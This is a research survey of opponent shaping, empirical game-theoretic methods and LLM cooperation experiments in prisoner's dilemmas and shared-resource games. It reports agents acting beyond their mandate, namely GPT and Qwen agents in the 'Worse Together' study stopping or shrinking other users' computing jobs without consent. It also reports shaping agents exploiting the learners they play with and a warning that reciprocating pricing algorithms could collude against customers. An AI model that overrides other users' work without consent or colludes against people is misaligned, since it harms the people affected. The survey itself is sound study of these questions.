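Researchers derived the update rules of LOLA, POLA and Advantage Alignment by hand. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used a computer search to find one. In their method, DUOS, a separate network updates a small policy after every match. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this network takes as input the agent's own record of the match, including the co-player's observed moves, and the agent's own payoff table. It then adjusts the probability of cooperating in each of the five states. During training, they rewarded the network for the agent's total return over 100 matches, mostly against naive learners and copies of itself. Later they added opponents trained to exploit it.

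In the test against a naive learner, both players began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. Averaged over 50 matches, DUOS earned 3.96 per round and the naive learner 0.90, in a game where mutual cooperation earns each player 3.

Lee and colleagues then checked whether DUOS had merely found a strategy that makes cooperation the best reply. They had DUOS play its final policy, now fixed, from the first match. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so its earlier cooperation must have come from the way DUOS changed its policy over time, which is good evidence of shaping.

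Coin Game has too many states for a separate adjustment in each, so Lee and colleagues trained a more limited rule for it. They sorted play into nine situations by which coin each player had last collected. In each situation, the rule could only multiply an ordinary policy-gradient step by a number between −1 and 1. After training, all nine multipliers were between 0.99 and 1, so the rule was practically identical to an ordinary policy gradient. DUOS came third of five methods in the Coin Game tournament.

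Lee and colleagues suspect that this rule was too restricted to shape anyone. The tournament partly supports this, since Shaper and M-FOS both did better in the same game and earned far more than the naive learners they met. But the restricted rule also did better in a further experiment, where they trained it only against copies of itself and credited each copy with the pair's average reward. Two such copies earned about 0.075 per step, compared with 0.014 for the tournament version playing itself. So the training partners and rewards may have mattered as well as the form of the rule. This variant does not show that the rule can shape a self-interested learner, because both copies were trained for their common benefit.

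### Which results could others reproduce?

Before running their tournaments, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results of the methods they wanted to compare. For nearly all of these checks, they decided in advance what would count as success.

| Method | What they checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Repeated prisoner's dilemma, exact gradients | Reproduced (−1.04 per round, originally −1.06) |
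| POLA | Memory-one prisoner's dilemma, exact gradients | Reproduced |
| M-FOS | Repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coin Game | Reproduced, with higher rewards than published in Coin Game |
| Shaper | Repeated prisoner's dilemma with shorter matches | Slightly below the target (2.97 instead of 3.15) |
| Advantage Alignment | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Failed in all six runs |
| Learning-aware policy gradients | Training against naive learners only | Reproduced |
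| Learning-aware policy gradients | Training against naive learners and other shapers | Failed |

The failed replications do not prove the original results wrong. No code was available for Advantage Alignment's experiment in the repeated game, and the paper does not give the payoffs, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on other software and tried two sets of payoffs. They also rebuilt the learning-aware method without the original code. For that method, however, the result they could not reproduce comes from mixed training, where Meulemans and colleagues say cooperation should emerge. None of these checks covered IPD in the Matrix or Commons Harvest, so the evidence from larger games still rests on the original experiments.

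### Cooperation or exploitation?

Since a shaping agent maximises its own reward, it will teach its co-player to cooperate without cooperating itself if that earns it more. Shaper's co-player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma earned −2.8 per round, less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports similar exploitation between language models in repeated matrix games. A fixed strategy could not keep a co-player below −2 once the co-player had found its best reply. The shaper probably does so by changing its behaviour before the co-player can learn the best reply to it, as DUOS did.

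The same happened in Coin Game. When the co-player began by cooperating, Shaper often left the co-player's coins alone, which helped teach the co-player to prefer its own colour. Later, Shaper took more and more of the co-player's coins, leaving just enough to keep it cooperating.

In IPD in the Matrix, by contrast, the two players' rewards were almost equal. One likely reason is that neither player earns anything until both have collected a coin. Khan and colleagues note that this gives a shaper an incentive to help its co-player learn quickly. In Coin Game, a shaper can collect coins without any help, so it gains more by exploiting a beginner than by helping it learn.

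Even mutual cooperation between shapers can harm others. Zhao and colleagues warn that pricing algorithms that learned to reciprocate would in effect collude against customers.

Two agents that have each learned to shape naive learners may also do badly together. Khan and colleagues paired their trained agents in IPD in the Matrix without updating their weights further. Two copies of Shaper earned 16.5 each and two copies of M-FOS earned 16.3 each, but Shaper and M-FOS earned only 7.3 and 5.1 when paired with each other, about as much as two naive learners. Two copies of the Good Shepherd earned nothing.

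## Can a Markov game be reduced to a small matrix game so that the old methods apply?

Reciprocating and shaping agents try to rebuild the tools of the prisoner's dilemma inside a larger game. A designer could instead shrink the game by finding a handful of sensible policies and letting the agent choose only among those. Each policy is then treated as a single action, so the agent can use matrix-game methods to learn which one earns the most reward. The agent still has to learn whether to cooperate, but no longer how, and it has perhaps ten policies to compare instead of $2^{400}$.

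*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of similar work in areas including auctions, markets and cyber-security. Analysts estimate an empirical payoff matrix for a few chosen strategies and solve it with ordinary game theory. Wellman and colleagues warn that such a matrix covers only some of the possible strategies.

### Sharing a power supply

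*Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2015) applies the idea to two players who share a limited supply of electricity. Each has ten tasks, each with a value, a power requirement and a time window. The players can store up to five units of power. If they try to use more than is available, a blackout empties the storage, the tasks fail, and each player who attempted one loses 2. The state consists of the hour, the stored power and the tasks now open, which gives 2,033 states (Crandall calls them stages). Every day starts again from hour 0.

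Each player has one valuable task that the other can block. Player 2's best task is worth 22.2 and has to run early in the morning, but there isn't enough power for it if player 1 has already run a task worth 7. Player 1's best task is worth 20.2 and has to run in the last hour, which is impossible if player 2 runs a task worth 5.7 the hour before. If player 2 blocks player 1's task, player 1 can retaliate by blocking player 2's the next morning. This threat deters player 2 only if both players' strategies take the past into account.

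Crandall first tried two learners that ignore history. One estimates how its partner behaves in each state and computes the best reply, and the other uses counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). With either one, the two players ended up blocking each other's best task, and CFR earned only 17.6 a day against itself. Adding history to the state is hardly practical, since two actions in each of 2,033 states already allow about $10^{612}$ policies. FolkEgal, the trigger strategy from Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm, earned 33.3 against itself. But FolkEgal does not learn, so it does well only with a partner that plays the other half of its plan. It averaged 12.8 against the five weakest algorithms in Crandall's tournament.

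Crandall's own method, MEGA, prepares a menu of strategies and learns which to use:

1. Find the best joint plan for various weightings of the two players' rewards, as Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm does. Two of the plans for the power game pay (11.3, 40.0) and (36.8, 32.7).
2. Add plans that alternate between two of these from day to day. Alternating between the two above pays (24.05, 36.35) on average.
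3. Keep up to five plans: FolkEgal's, the best one for each player that still leaves the other its guaranteed minimum, and two more that differ as much as possible from the rest.
4. Turn each plan into a *leader*, which plays its part and retaliates against costly departures, and a *follower*, which plays its part unconditionally.
5. Add two more followers. One is the best-reply learner, and the other is the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff.
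6. Add a *preventative* strategy, called Bouncer, which keeps the two players' payoffs as equal as it can, whatever this costs. Many learners cannot connect today's punishment with what they did yesterday, so Bouncer tries to make a deviation unprofitable in the first place.
7. Each day, choose one of these strategies (13 at most), follow it until the day ends, and update.

Crandall calls the strategies experts. Choosing among them is a bandit problem, the standard model of a gambler who tries several slot machines to find out which pays best. MEGA works with any bandit algorithm, and the most successful one was S++. It keeps an aspiration level $\alpha$, the payoff per round it treats as achievable, and considers only experts that could reach it. After following one for $m$ rounds with an average payoff of $R$, it updates

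$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda^m\alpha + (1-\lambda^m)R,$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1 and exploiting a cooperator 5. With an aspiration of 3.5, S++ ignores mutual cooperation and tries a plan that alternates between cooperating and exploiting, which would pay 4. If the partner refuses and S++ earns 1 per round, then with $\lambda = 0.9$ its aspiration falls to 3.25, 3.03 and 2.82. After three bad rounds, mutual cooperation is good enough.

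The reduction preserves three properties of the full game. The agent can still guarantee itself as high a payoff as in the full game. It can eventually find a best reply to any partner whose fixed policy depends only on the current state. Two leaders that follow the same plan are in a Nash equilibrium of the full repeated game. The proofs cover two players who know the rules and see each other's actions, in a game that restarts from the same state every round.

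### Against other algorithms

Crandall then ran a tournament with ten algorithms in three games, with 500 rounds per match. One game was a prisoner's dilemma with several moves per round. In another, the Block Game, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A player scores points if the three blocks share a colour, share a shape, or have nothing in common.

| Algorithm | Power supply | Prisoner's dilemma with several moves | Block Game |
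|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA with S++ | 24.4 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| CFR | 21.2 | 9.8 | 20.8 |
| Best-reply learner | 21.0 | 8.5 | 19.5 |
| FolkEgal | 19.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| MEGA with Exp3 | 19.4 | 9.6 | 17.7 |

The last row shows that a good set of experts is not enough. Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm with a no-regret guarantee, had the same experts as S++ but was still spreading its choices across most of them after 500 rounds. Speed also matters, because CFR was ahead of all the others for the first 50 rounds, before the agents using S++ established cooperation.

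### With people

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms in 144 types of repeated two-by-two game. One of them, S++, came first or second on all six measures, whether matches lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, two well-known strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, had average ranks of about 15 and 18. So strategies that do well in the prisoner's dilemma can do poorly even in other matrix games, let alone in Markov games.

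S++ was less successful with people. When it played four repeated matrix games with a human partner, both players cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, although pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues therefore developed S#, a version that lets the players send each other messages from a fixed list before each round. A leader announces its offer, threatens to punish a partner who departs from it, and later says it forgives them. S# also favours experts that fit its partner's last proposal, but gives less weight to proposals from partners who break their word.

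In the final study, 66 people played three matrix games. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more than either of those pairings, largely because people broke promises or abandoned cooperation that was already working more often than S# did.

Communicating is harder when a round has several moves. In a matrix game S# can propose an exact sequence of joint actions, but in the Block Game it says something like "Let's cooperate" and leaves the partner to work out the details. An early version that could speak but not listen still earned substantially more when playing with people if it could send messages. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a round of the Block Game has only six moves.

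### Finding the policies automatically

MEGA computes its menu from the rules of the game. When the agent sees only images, it has to find the policies some other way. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extract one cooperative and one selfish policy from random play. They call the procedure GameDistill:

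1. Let two untrained agents play, and save the last three states before every reward.
2. Train a network to predict both players' rewards from these short sequences, along with some feature of the game, such as the colour of the coin.
3. Sort the network's internal representations of the sequences into two clusters.
4. Train one policy to imitate the actions in each cluster.

In a 3-by-3 Coin Game with the other player removed, the cooperative policy took 8.4 per cent of the other player's coins, and the selfish policy took 99.4 per cent. Coin Game suits this method unusually well because a coin's colour shows at once whether taking it does harm. In Clean Up, sequences of three states before a reward would probably leave out most of the cleaning.

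During the game itself, the agent decides at every step which of the two policies to follow. To make cooperation easier to learn, Badjatiya and colleagues add a *status-quo loss*. The agent imagines that both players repeat their last actions for $\kappa$ more steps, where $\kappa$ is a random number from 1 to 10, and also learns from the imagined return

$$\hat R_t = \frac{1-\gamma^{\kappa}}{1-\gamma}\,r_{t-1} + \gamma^{\kappa}R_t.$$

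Here $r_{t-1}$ is the last reward and $R_t$ is the actual return from now on. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player receives −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and a player who cooperates with a defector receives −3. With $\gamma = 0.96$ and $\kappa = 10$, an exploited player's return over the imagined stretch is −25.1, compared with −16.8 under mutual defection. The exploited player therefore soon stops cooperating. This makes exploitation brief and leaves a choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

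Over 20 runs, agents with this loss averaged close to −1 per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, compared with about −1.2 for LOLA with sampled gradients and −2 for selfish learners. In Coin Game, almost all the coins they took were their own colour. They also learned to defect against a partner who always defected and against one who always cooperated.

The formula assumes that a player could earn the last reward again. This is true in a repeated matrix game, but in the two-state donation game a defection leads to the bad state, where exploiting a cooperator earns less. Imagining ten more steps of the same reward would therefore overstate the value of exploitation.

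### A missing policy can reverse the answer

An invented game shows how much can depend on which policies the matrix game includes. Two players share a field that is fresh, worn or ruined. While it is fresh or worn, they play the usual prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0. Any defection turns a fresh field into a worn one and ruins a worn one forever, after which nobody earns anything. If both cooperate on a worn field, it becomes fresh again. Play starts on a fresh field, and the discount factor is 0.9.

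An analyst might include only two policies, always cooperating and always defecting. A third policy is *skimming*, which means defecting while the field is fresh and cooperating while it is worn. The table gives the row player's value.

| Own policy | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects | Co-player skims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 0 | 14.2 |
| Defect | 7.6 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Skim | 35.3 | 1 | 19.5 |

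With only the first two policies, the game is a Stag Hunt and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Adding skimming removes that equilibrium, because a skimmer earns 35.3 against a cooperator without ruining the field. Both players skimming is now an equilibrium, at 19.5 each. A fourth policy is a trigger strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. A skimmer earns only 4 against it, and two players who use it can again sustain the full 30.

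Analysts can check for omitted deviations by measuring regret, which here means the most a player could gain by switching to any other policy. The regret for mutual cooperation is 0 in the two-policy game and 5.3 in the full game. If analysts can't compute the best reply, they can train a new agent to approximate it. The methods surveyed in *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) automate this by repeatedly training replies to the current policies and adding them to the table. Their estimate of regret depends on the quality of the trained reply, so mutual cooperation would still look stable if the learner failed to discover skimming.

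*Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) notes that the lowest regret within a menu is zero exactly when the menu contains an equilibrium of the full game. This is a weak test for a social dilemma. Mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the field game, so the two-policy menu passes. Training replies to single policies would not find the trigger strategy either, because the best reply to each of the three policies in the table is one of those three. MEGA avoids this problem by including trigger strategies in the menu from the start.

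Two policies can also be too few because cooperation comes in degrees. In an example by Willis and colleagues, players contribute to a public fund that multiplies small contributions by more than large ones. Suppose four players have 1 dollar each, the fund multiplies the first half of each contribution by 3 and the second half by 1.2, and players keep half of their earnings and share the rest equally among the others. Contributing everything then earns a player 2.5 cents more than contributing nothing, so we would predict full cooperation from a table with only those two policies. But contributing half earns 12.5 cents more than contributing nothing, so a self-interested player will contribute half.

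### Changing course, and starting somewhere else

A skimmer uses only the two original policies, switching between them at the right moments. The two-policy table is therefore enough for two companies that each submit a finished program, but it leaves out most of the options of players who can switch at every step, as in Badjatiya and colleagues' method. MEGA also keeps one expert for a whole round, but its leaders can start retaliating within the round, so a partner who switches does less damage.

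The starting state matters for a similar reason. Suppose that, against a cooperator, defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 3 from one starting state, while defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 5 from another. If both states are equally common, the averages are 3.5 for defecting and 4 for cooperating. Cooperation looks stable in the averaged table, but a player who can see the starting state will defect half the time. Crandall's power game avoids this problem because every day begins in the same state. In one long episode without restarts, an agent would need a new table whenever the state changed enough to alter which action is better, as it does after a permanent capture.

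### Two ways to cooperate

A single row labelled "cooperate" is also misleading when players can cooperate in several incompatible ways. In the Block Game, players can each settle for a modest set and earn 18 points every round, or take turns getting the best set and average 25. Taking turns requires whoever gives way first to trust the other to give way in return.

Whiting, Gautam and colleagues studied a version of this game played for money in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020). Without communication, pairs of people mostly chose the modest sets, and none of the ten pairs took turns. Pairs of S# agents often learned to take turns and almost never settled for the modest sets. People and a robot that used S# but gave no signals cooperated in only about 25 per cent of rounds and often fought until both lost money. Cooperation more than doubled when the robot explained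 its strategy or merely showed emotions.

In another test, a human assistant secretly followed S#'s instructions, and the results were similar to those with the silent robot. This suggests that the strategy mattered more than the partner being a machine, although only ten people took part. S# ignores the modest sets at first because they fall short of its aspiration level. Both kinds of player cooperated with their own kind, so a two-by-two table estimated from games within either kind would not have predicted the fighting between them.

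According to Stastny and colleagues, such conflicts are easiest to settle when the game is symmetric and the players can toss a shared coin. They can then pick one of two opposite arrangements at random, which is fair by any impartial standard. In an asymmetric game, no coin toss is fair by every such standard.

### A stable table with unstable learning

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) tested whether the small payoff table stays the same as the environment becomes more complicated. They used a Stag Hunt on a 5-by-5 grid. Two agents earn 25 each if they reach the stag together, and an agent that reaches it alone loses 1. A plant is worth 2. The episode ends once both agents have received a reward, so the game resembles a single round of the matrix game.

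Yasir and colleagues made eight versions of the game by fixing or randomising the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and the stag's movements. They trained independent PPO agents five times in each version. In five versions, the agents learned a mixture of hunting and foraging. In the other three, they foraged almost exclusively, and their combined reward was about 4, compared with 50 for hunting together. The stag moved at random in all three of these versions, but also in one of the five where the agents learned to hunt.

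The agents could learn to hunt in these three versions. When Yasir and colleagues trained them without any reward for plants and then restored it, the agents kept hunting together much of the time. The researchers could then compare these cooperative policies with the foraging ones in an empirical payoff matrix. The last column below, calculated from the other four, shows how likely the partner must be to use the hunting policy before hunting is the better choice.

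| Random elements | R | S | T | P | Partner must hunt with probability above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's movement | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Stag's movement, agents' start | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 14% |
| Stag's movement, both starts | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 19% |

All three tables are Stag Hunts, so the added randomness did not change the type of game. But from the first row to the last, the value of joint hunting fell by almost half, and the confidence a player needs in its partner nearly doubled.

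Yet the tables don't explain why the agents foraged. Yasir and colleagues describe mutual foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium, but by the usual definition hunting is risk-dominant in every row, since the required probability is well below a half. In a further experiment, a single learner that controlled both agents and maximised their combined reward did poorly in the same three versions, even though it faced no conflict of interest and had no partner to distrust. Hunting was probably hard to discover, because two untrained agents rarely step onto a wandering stag at the same moment. Longer training and a search for better settings did not help.

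Yasir and colleagues varied only the amount of randomness, on one small grid with two agents, and did not estimate tables for the five easier versions. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether the table would still apply on a larger map or with more players.

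## Do prisoner's dilemma results for language models predict behaviour in changing environments?

The agents in the earlier sections mostly learned each game from scratch or followed rules that a designer supplied. A language model's training data already contains a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, including which strategies won Axelrod's tournaments. Researchers can describe the game in a prompt and get a move without further training, which makes it an easy test of whether a model cooperates. However, the move may reflect the material about the game in the training data.

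Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a language model's results in the prisoner's dilemma predict its behaviour in a changing environment. A direct test would run many models on both the prisoner's dilemma and a game with changing states, and report how closely the results correlate. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that prisoner's dilemma results would be a poor predictor.

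### Repeated games with fixed payoffs

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 in six families of two-by-two games. Each match lasted ten rounds, and the payoffs did not change between rounds. The prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and the history so far, and used neutral labels such as "Option J" and "Option F".

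GPT-4 earned 87 per cent of the most it could have earned in the prisoner's dilemma family. It started by cooperating, but it never cooperated again with a player that defected once and then cooperated in every later round, which is close to grim trigger. It resumed cooperating when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Because the last round was known in advance, constant defection was also the equilibrium, so GPT-4's behaviour here is weak evidence of how it would play open-ended games.

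GPT-4 did worse in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. Against a partner who alternated between the options, it kept choosing its own favourite, although it could predict the alternation from the fifth round onwards. It began to take turns when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing. So a good score in one matrix game did not guarantee good play even in another matrix game.

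A model's cooperation rate may not hold for its successor either. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

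The average cooperation rate also does not show when a model defects. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about 56 per cent of the time overall but never in the tenth and last round, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in that round 57 per cent of the time.

### Resources that can run out

Most experiments with changing states build on GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced. Five agents running the same language model share a resource such as a fishery. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish reproduce, so this month's catch affects how much is available next month. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock collapses first.

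In *Cooperate or Collapse*, even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs, and agents that could not talk to each other overused it by 22 per cent. The paper suggests that the agents failed to foresee the long-term effects of greedy choices. Part of its evidence is that one extra sentence in the prompt made the resource last four months longer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes this sentence, which warns that the stock will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. The warning gives the agents the result of the calculation and also reminds them of the common interest, so either could explain the improvement. In a prisoner's dilemma prompt, the payoff table already states the consequences of each move, so a model's answer shows little about whether it could work them out.

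Later versions change the rules or the relationships between the agents. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the agents write and vote on their own rules, which can include fines and expulsion. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the whole-group survival rate by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to feed all five agents. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool, a power neither player has in the prisoner's dilemma.

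Some "common-pool" experiments have no changing stock. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), each model decides only once how much to extract, so the experiment is closer to a one-round prisoner's dilemma than to GovSim.

### When the failure is not defection

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied more practical tasks in which agents act for different users. It compared teams with one agent per user to a single coordinator acting for everyone, in 77 scenarios. The state changes in all four environments, because an agent that spends money or books an appointment leaves less for the others.

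The largest losses came when agents acting for 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for computing jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible value.

| Model | Coordinator | Team that can communicate | Team that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Greed does not explain these results well. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Opus 5 agents never stopped or shrank another user's jobs without consent, whereas GPT and Qwen agents did so 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Yet episodes with such interference usually had higher total scores than other episodes of the same scenario, perhaps because the interference freed budget for more important jobs. An experimenter who counted interference as defection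 would therefore often have been wrong about its effect on the group.

Clearer roles and instructions helped a great deal. Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when they were given an extra agent that only directed the others and was told to rank jobs by value. In a clinic where agents competed for appointments, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent.

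Knowing how often each agent makes a choice may not be enough to predict what a group achieves. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine agents a choice between services with limited capacity. In one condition, all nine agents received the same random number, and in the other they received different ones. Both conditions used the same numbers across all groups, and two models chose each service at nearly the same rate in both. But the groups completed more requests when their members had different numbers. Agents with identical information tend to make identical choices and crowd the same service, and a cooperation rate averaged over separate matches does not show this crowding.

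### The closest comparisons

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the same three models in games with and without changing states. Each model wrote strategies for a user who cared about the group and for a selfish one, first in words and then as code. Every game lasted 20 rounds.

Two of the games have fixed payoffs. One is a public goods game, in which each contribution doubles and everyone shares the result, so it has the same conflict as the prisoner's dilemma. The other pays everyone a bonus if at least half of the players contribute.

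In the third game, the players harvest a stock that grows back. With four players and a full stock of 16 units, a restrained player takes 2 units and an intensive player takes 4. If all four are restrained, the stock recovers completely. If one harvests intensively, the next round's stock is only 13.5 units, and if all four do, nothing is left for the rest of the game.

The table shows the percentage of the time the strategies cooperated, averaged over every possible history of the other players' moves in a shorter, seven-round version of the game.

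| Model | Group-minded, public goods | Group-minded, changing stock | Selfish, public goods | Selfish, changing stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 51 | 8 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39 | 33 | 14 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67 | 67 | 9 | 15 |

For group-minded users, Gemini's strategies cooperated least in both games. For selfish users, Gemini's strategies cooperated most in the public goods game and least in the game with a changing stock, while Claude's cooperated least in the first and most in the second. Three models are too few for a meaningful correlation, and the average includes many histories that would rarely occur in real play.

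The results of actual play differed too. Gemini's strategies were the most robust in the public goods game, where even groups of selfish strategies did fairly well. In the resource game, Gemini's group-minded strategies worked in groups of four, but a group of 64 achieved only half of the possible welfare. Group-minded strategies from the other two models did well at every group size.

Willis and colleagues suggest that strategies in the resource game responded more to the remaining stock than to the other players' actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can respond only to the other player's moves and the round number. Mutual defection in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma leaves both players worse off, but in the resource game it is part of the best plan for the group, because leftover stock is worth nothing once the game ends. Gemini 3 Pro's habit of defecting at the end would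 therefore count against it in the prisoner's dilemma but in its favour in the resource game.

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 models in six economic games, which did not include the prisoner's dilemma. They then formed teams of agents running each model, and the teams wrote scientific reports using a shared budget that shrank with use. They conclude that behaviour in the games predicts how well the teams do, even after accounting for general ability.

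However, the direction of the prediction varied. Models that contributed more to their group in the public goods game wrote reports that were less accurate and less complete, but of higher quality. Models that took more from a common pool also wrote less accurate reports of higher quality. In the version where players could punish each other for taking too much, models that took more wrote lower-quality reports. The two measures of taking are closely related, so the analysis may have had trouble separating their effects. The teams also shared a task, so an agent that saved budget for others was not giving up a reward of its own.

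Which models cooperate can also vary from game to game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length free-ride in public goods games, while Kumar and colleagues found no such general difference across their six games.

### Does cooperative training carry over?

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests whether one language model, the shaper, can steer how another learns. It trains Gemma 2 models with 2 billion parameters in repeated two-by-two games with fixed payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each per round. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner 0.10. In Stag Hunt, where the shaper had no reason to exploit its co-player, both earned 3.96, while two ordinary learners earned 1.30 each. None of these experiments used games with changing states, although the method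 could in principle be applied to them.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games in which players divide items or coins. How much each player values the items or coins changes from round to round, and the players do best when whoever values something more gets it. But the new values do not depend on what the players did before, so being greedy in one round cannot lower the values in later rounds.

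In all three games, ordinary reinforcement learning made every model greedy, including models that had started out fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. Advantage Alignment, which rewards an agent for helping a co-player when the agent has been doing well, produced mostly cooperative agents that were hard to exploit, but in two of eight training runs the agents still became greedy.

Other results did not carry over. Piche and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and measured the average reward when the trained agents played each other.

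| Version of the method | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing items | Dividing coins after a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No practice against earlier versions of the agent | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between games with the same random draws | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Testing only the prisoner's dilemma would have suggested that the training method didn't need two features that mattered in games about dividing items and dividing coins. Practice against earlier versions of the agents hardly mattered in the prisoner's dilemma, but without it the agents became greedy when dividing items. Comparing games with the same random draws was essential for dividing coins, but made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no random draws. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat also worked in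 the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

Weis and colleagues suggest that training against varied co-players could also make larger models cooperate, but they did not test language models. It is still unknown whether any of these training methods would teach a language model to preserve a resource such as the apples in Harvest.

### Other explanations for a difference

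A model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and then empties a fishery may have recognised the first game. Neutral labels only partly prevent this, because the payoffs keep the same pattern. In Affonso's experiments, GPT-5 Nano justified defecting under neutral labels by calling it the "dominant strategy". The model could have worked this out from the payoffs, so the phrase does not prove that it remembered the game. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of GovSim, which has been public since 2024.

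The wording of the prompt could also be responsible. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, changing only the action labels raised a model's initial cooperation rate from about 25 to 75 per cent. When Akata and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts, GPT-4 remained unforgiving in all but two versions, both of which gave payoffs in coins. A fair comparison would therefore need several wordings of each game.

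Changing environments also give a model more to read and remember. A ten-round prisoner's dilemma fits into a short prompt, while GovSim agents must track months of catches and conversations. In the clinic that Paliskara and colleagues studied, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded in 92.8 per cent of cases when each patient gave all the facts in one call, but only 56.9 per cent when the facts arrived over several calls. The coordinator's success rate fell much less, from 96.8 to 92.6 per cent. The teams seem to have struggled mainly to combine information across agents, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of a longer context.

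Finally, the model may prefer to preserve the resource but plan badly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) calculates the exact best response to fixed partners in a game where contributions build up in a common pool. This helps separate mistakes from generosity, since a contribution is wasted once the pool has reached its target or can no longer reach it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and decision errors together, including in a game where a resource collapses if the stock falls too low. It also warns that environmental outcomes in different games may not be on comparable scales, which would complicate correlating them.

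A simpler check is to have a single coordinator act for everyone, since it has no rival to exploit. In the shared-budget task, Sonnet 5 teams fell 88 percentage points short of the best possible result, and the coordinator fell 68 points short. For Opus 5, the gaps were 70 and 36 points. This suggests that about three quarters of the Sonnet 5 teams' shortfall and half of the Opus 5 teams' would have occurred without any conflict between agents. The split is approximate because a coordinator has to keep track of every user's jobs at once and may make mistakes that a team would not.
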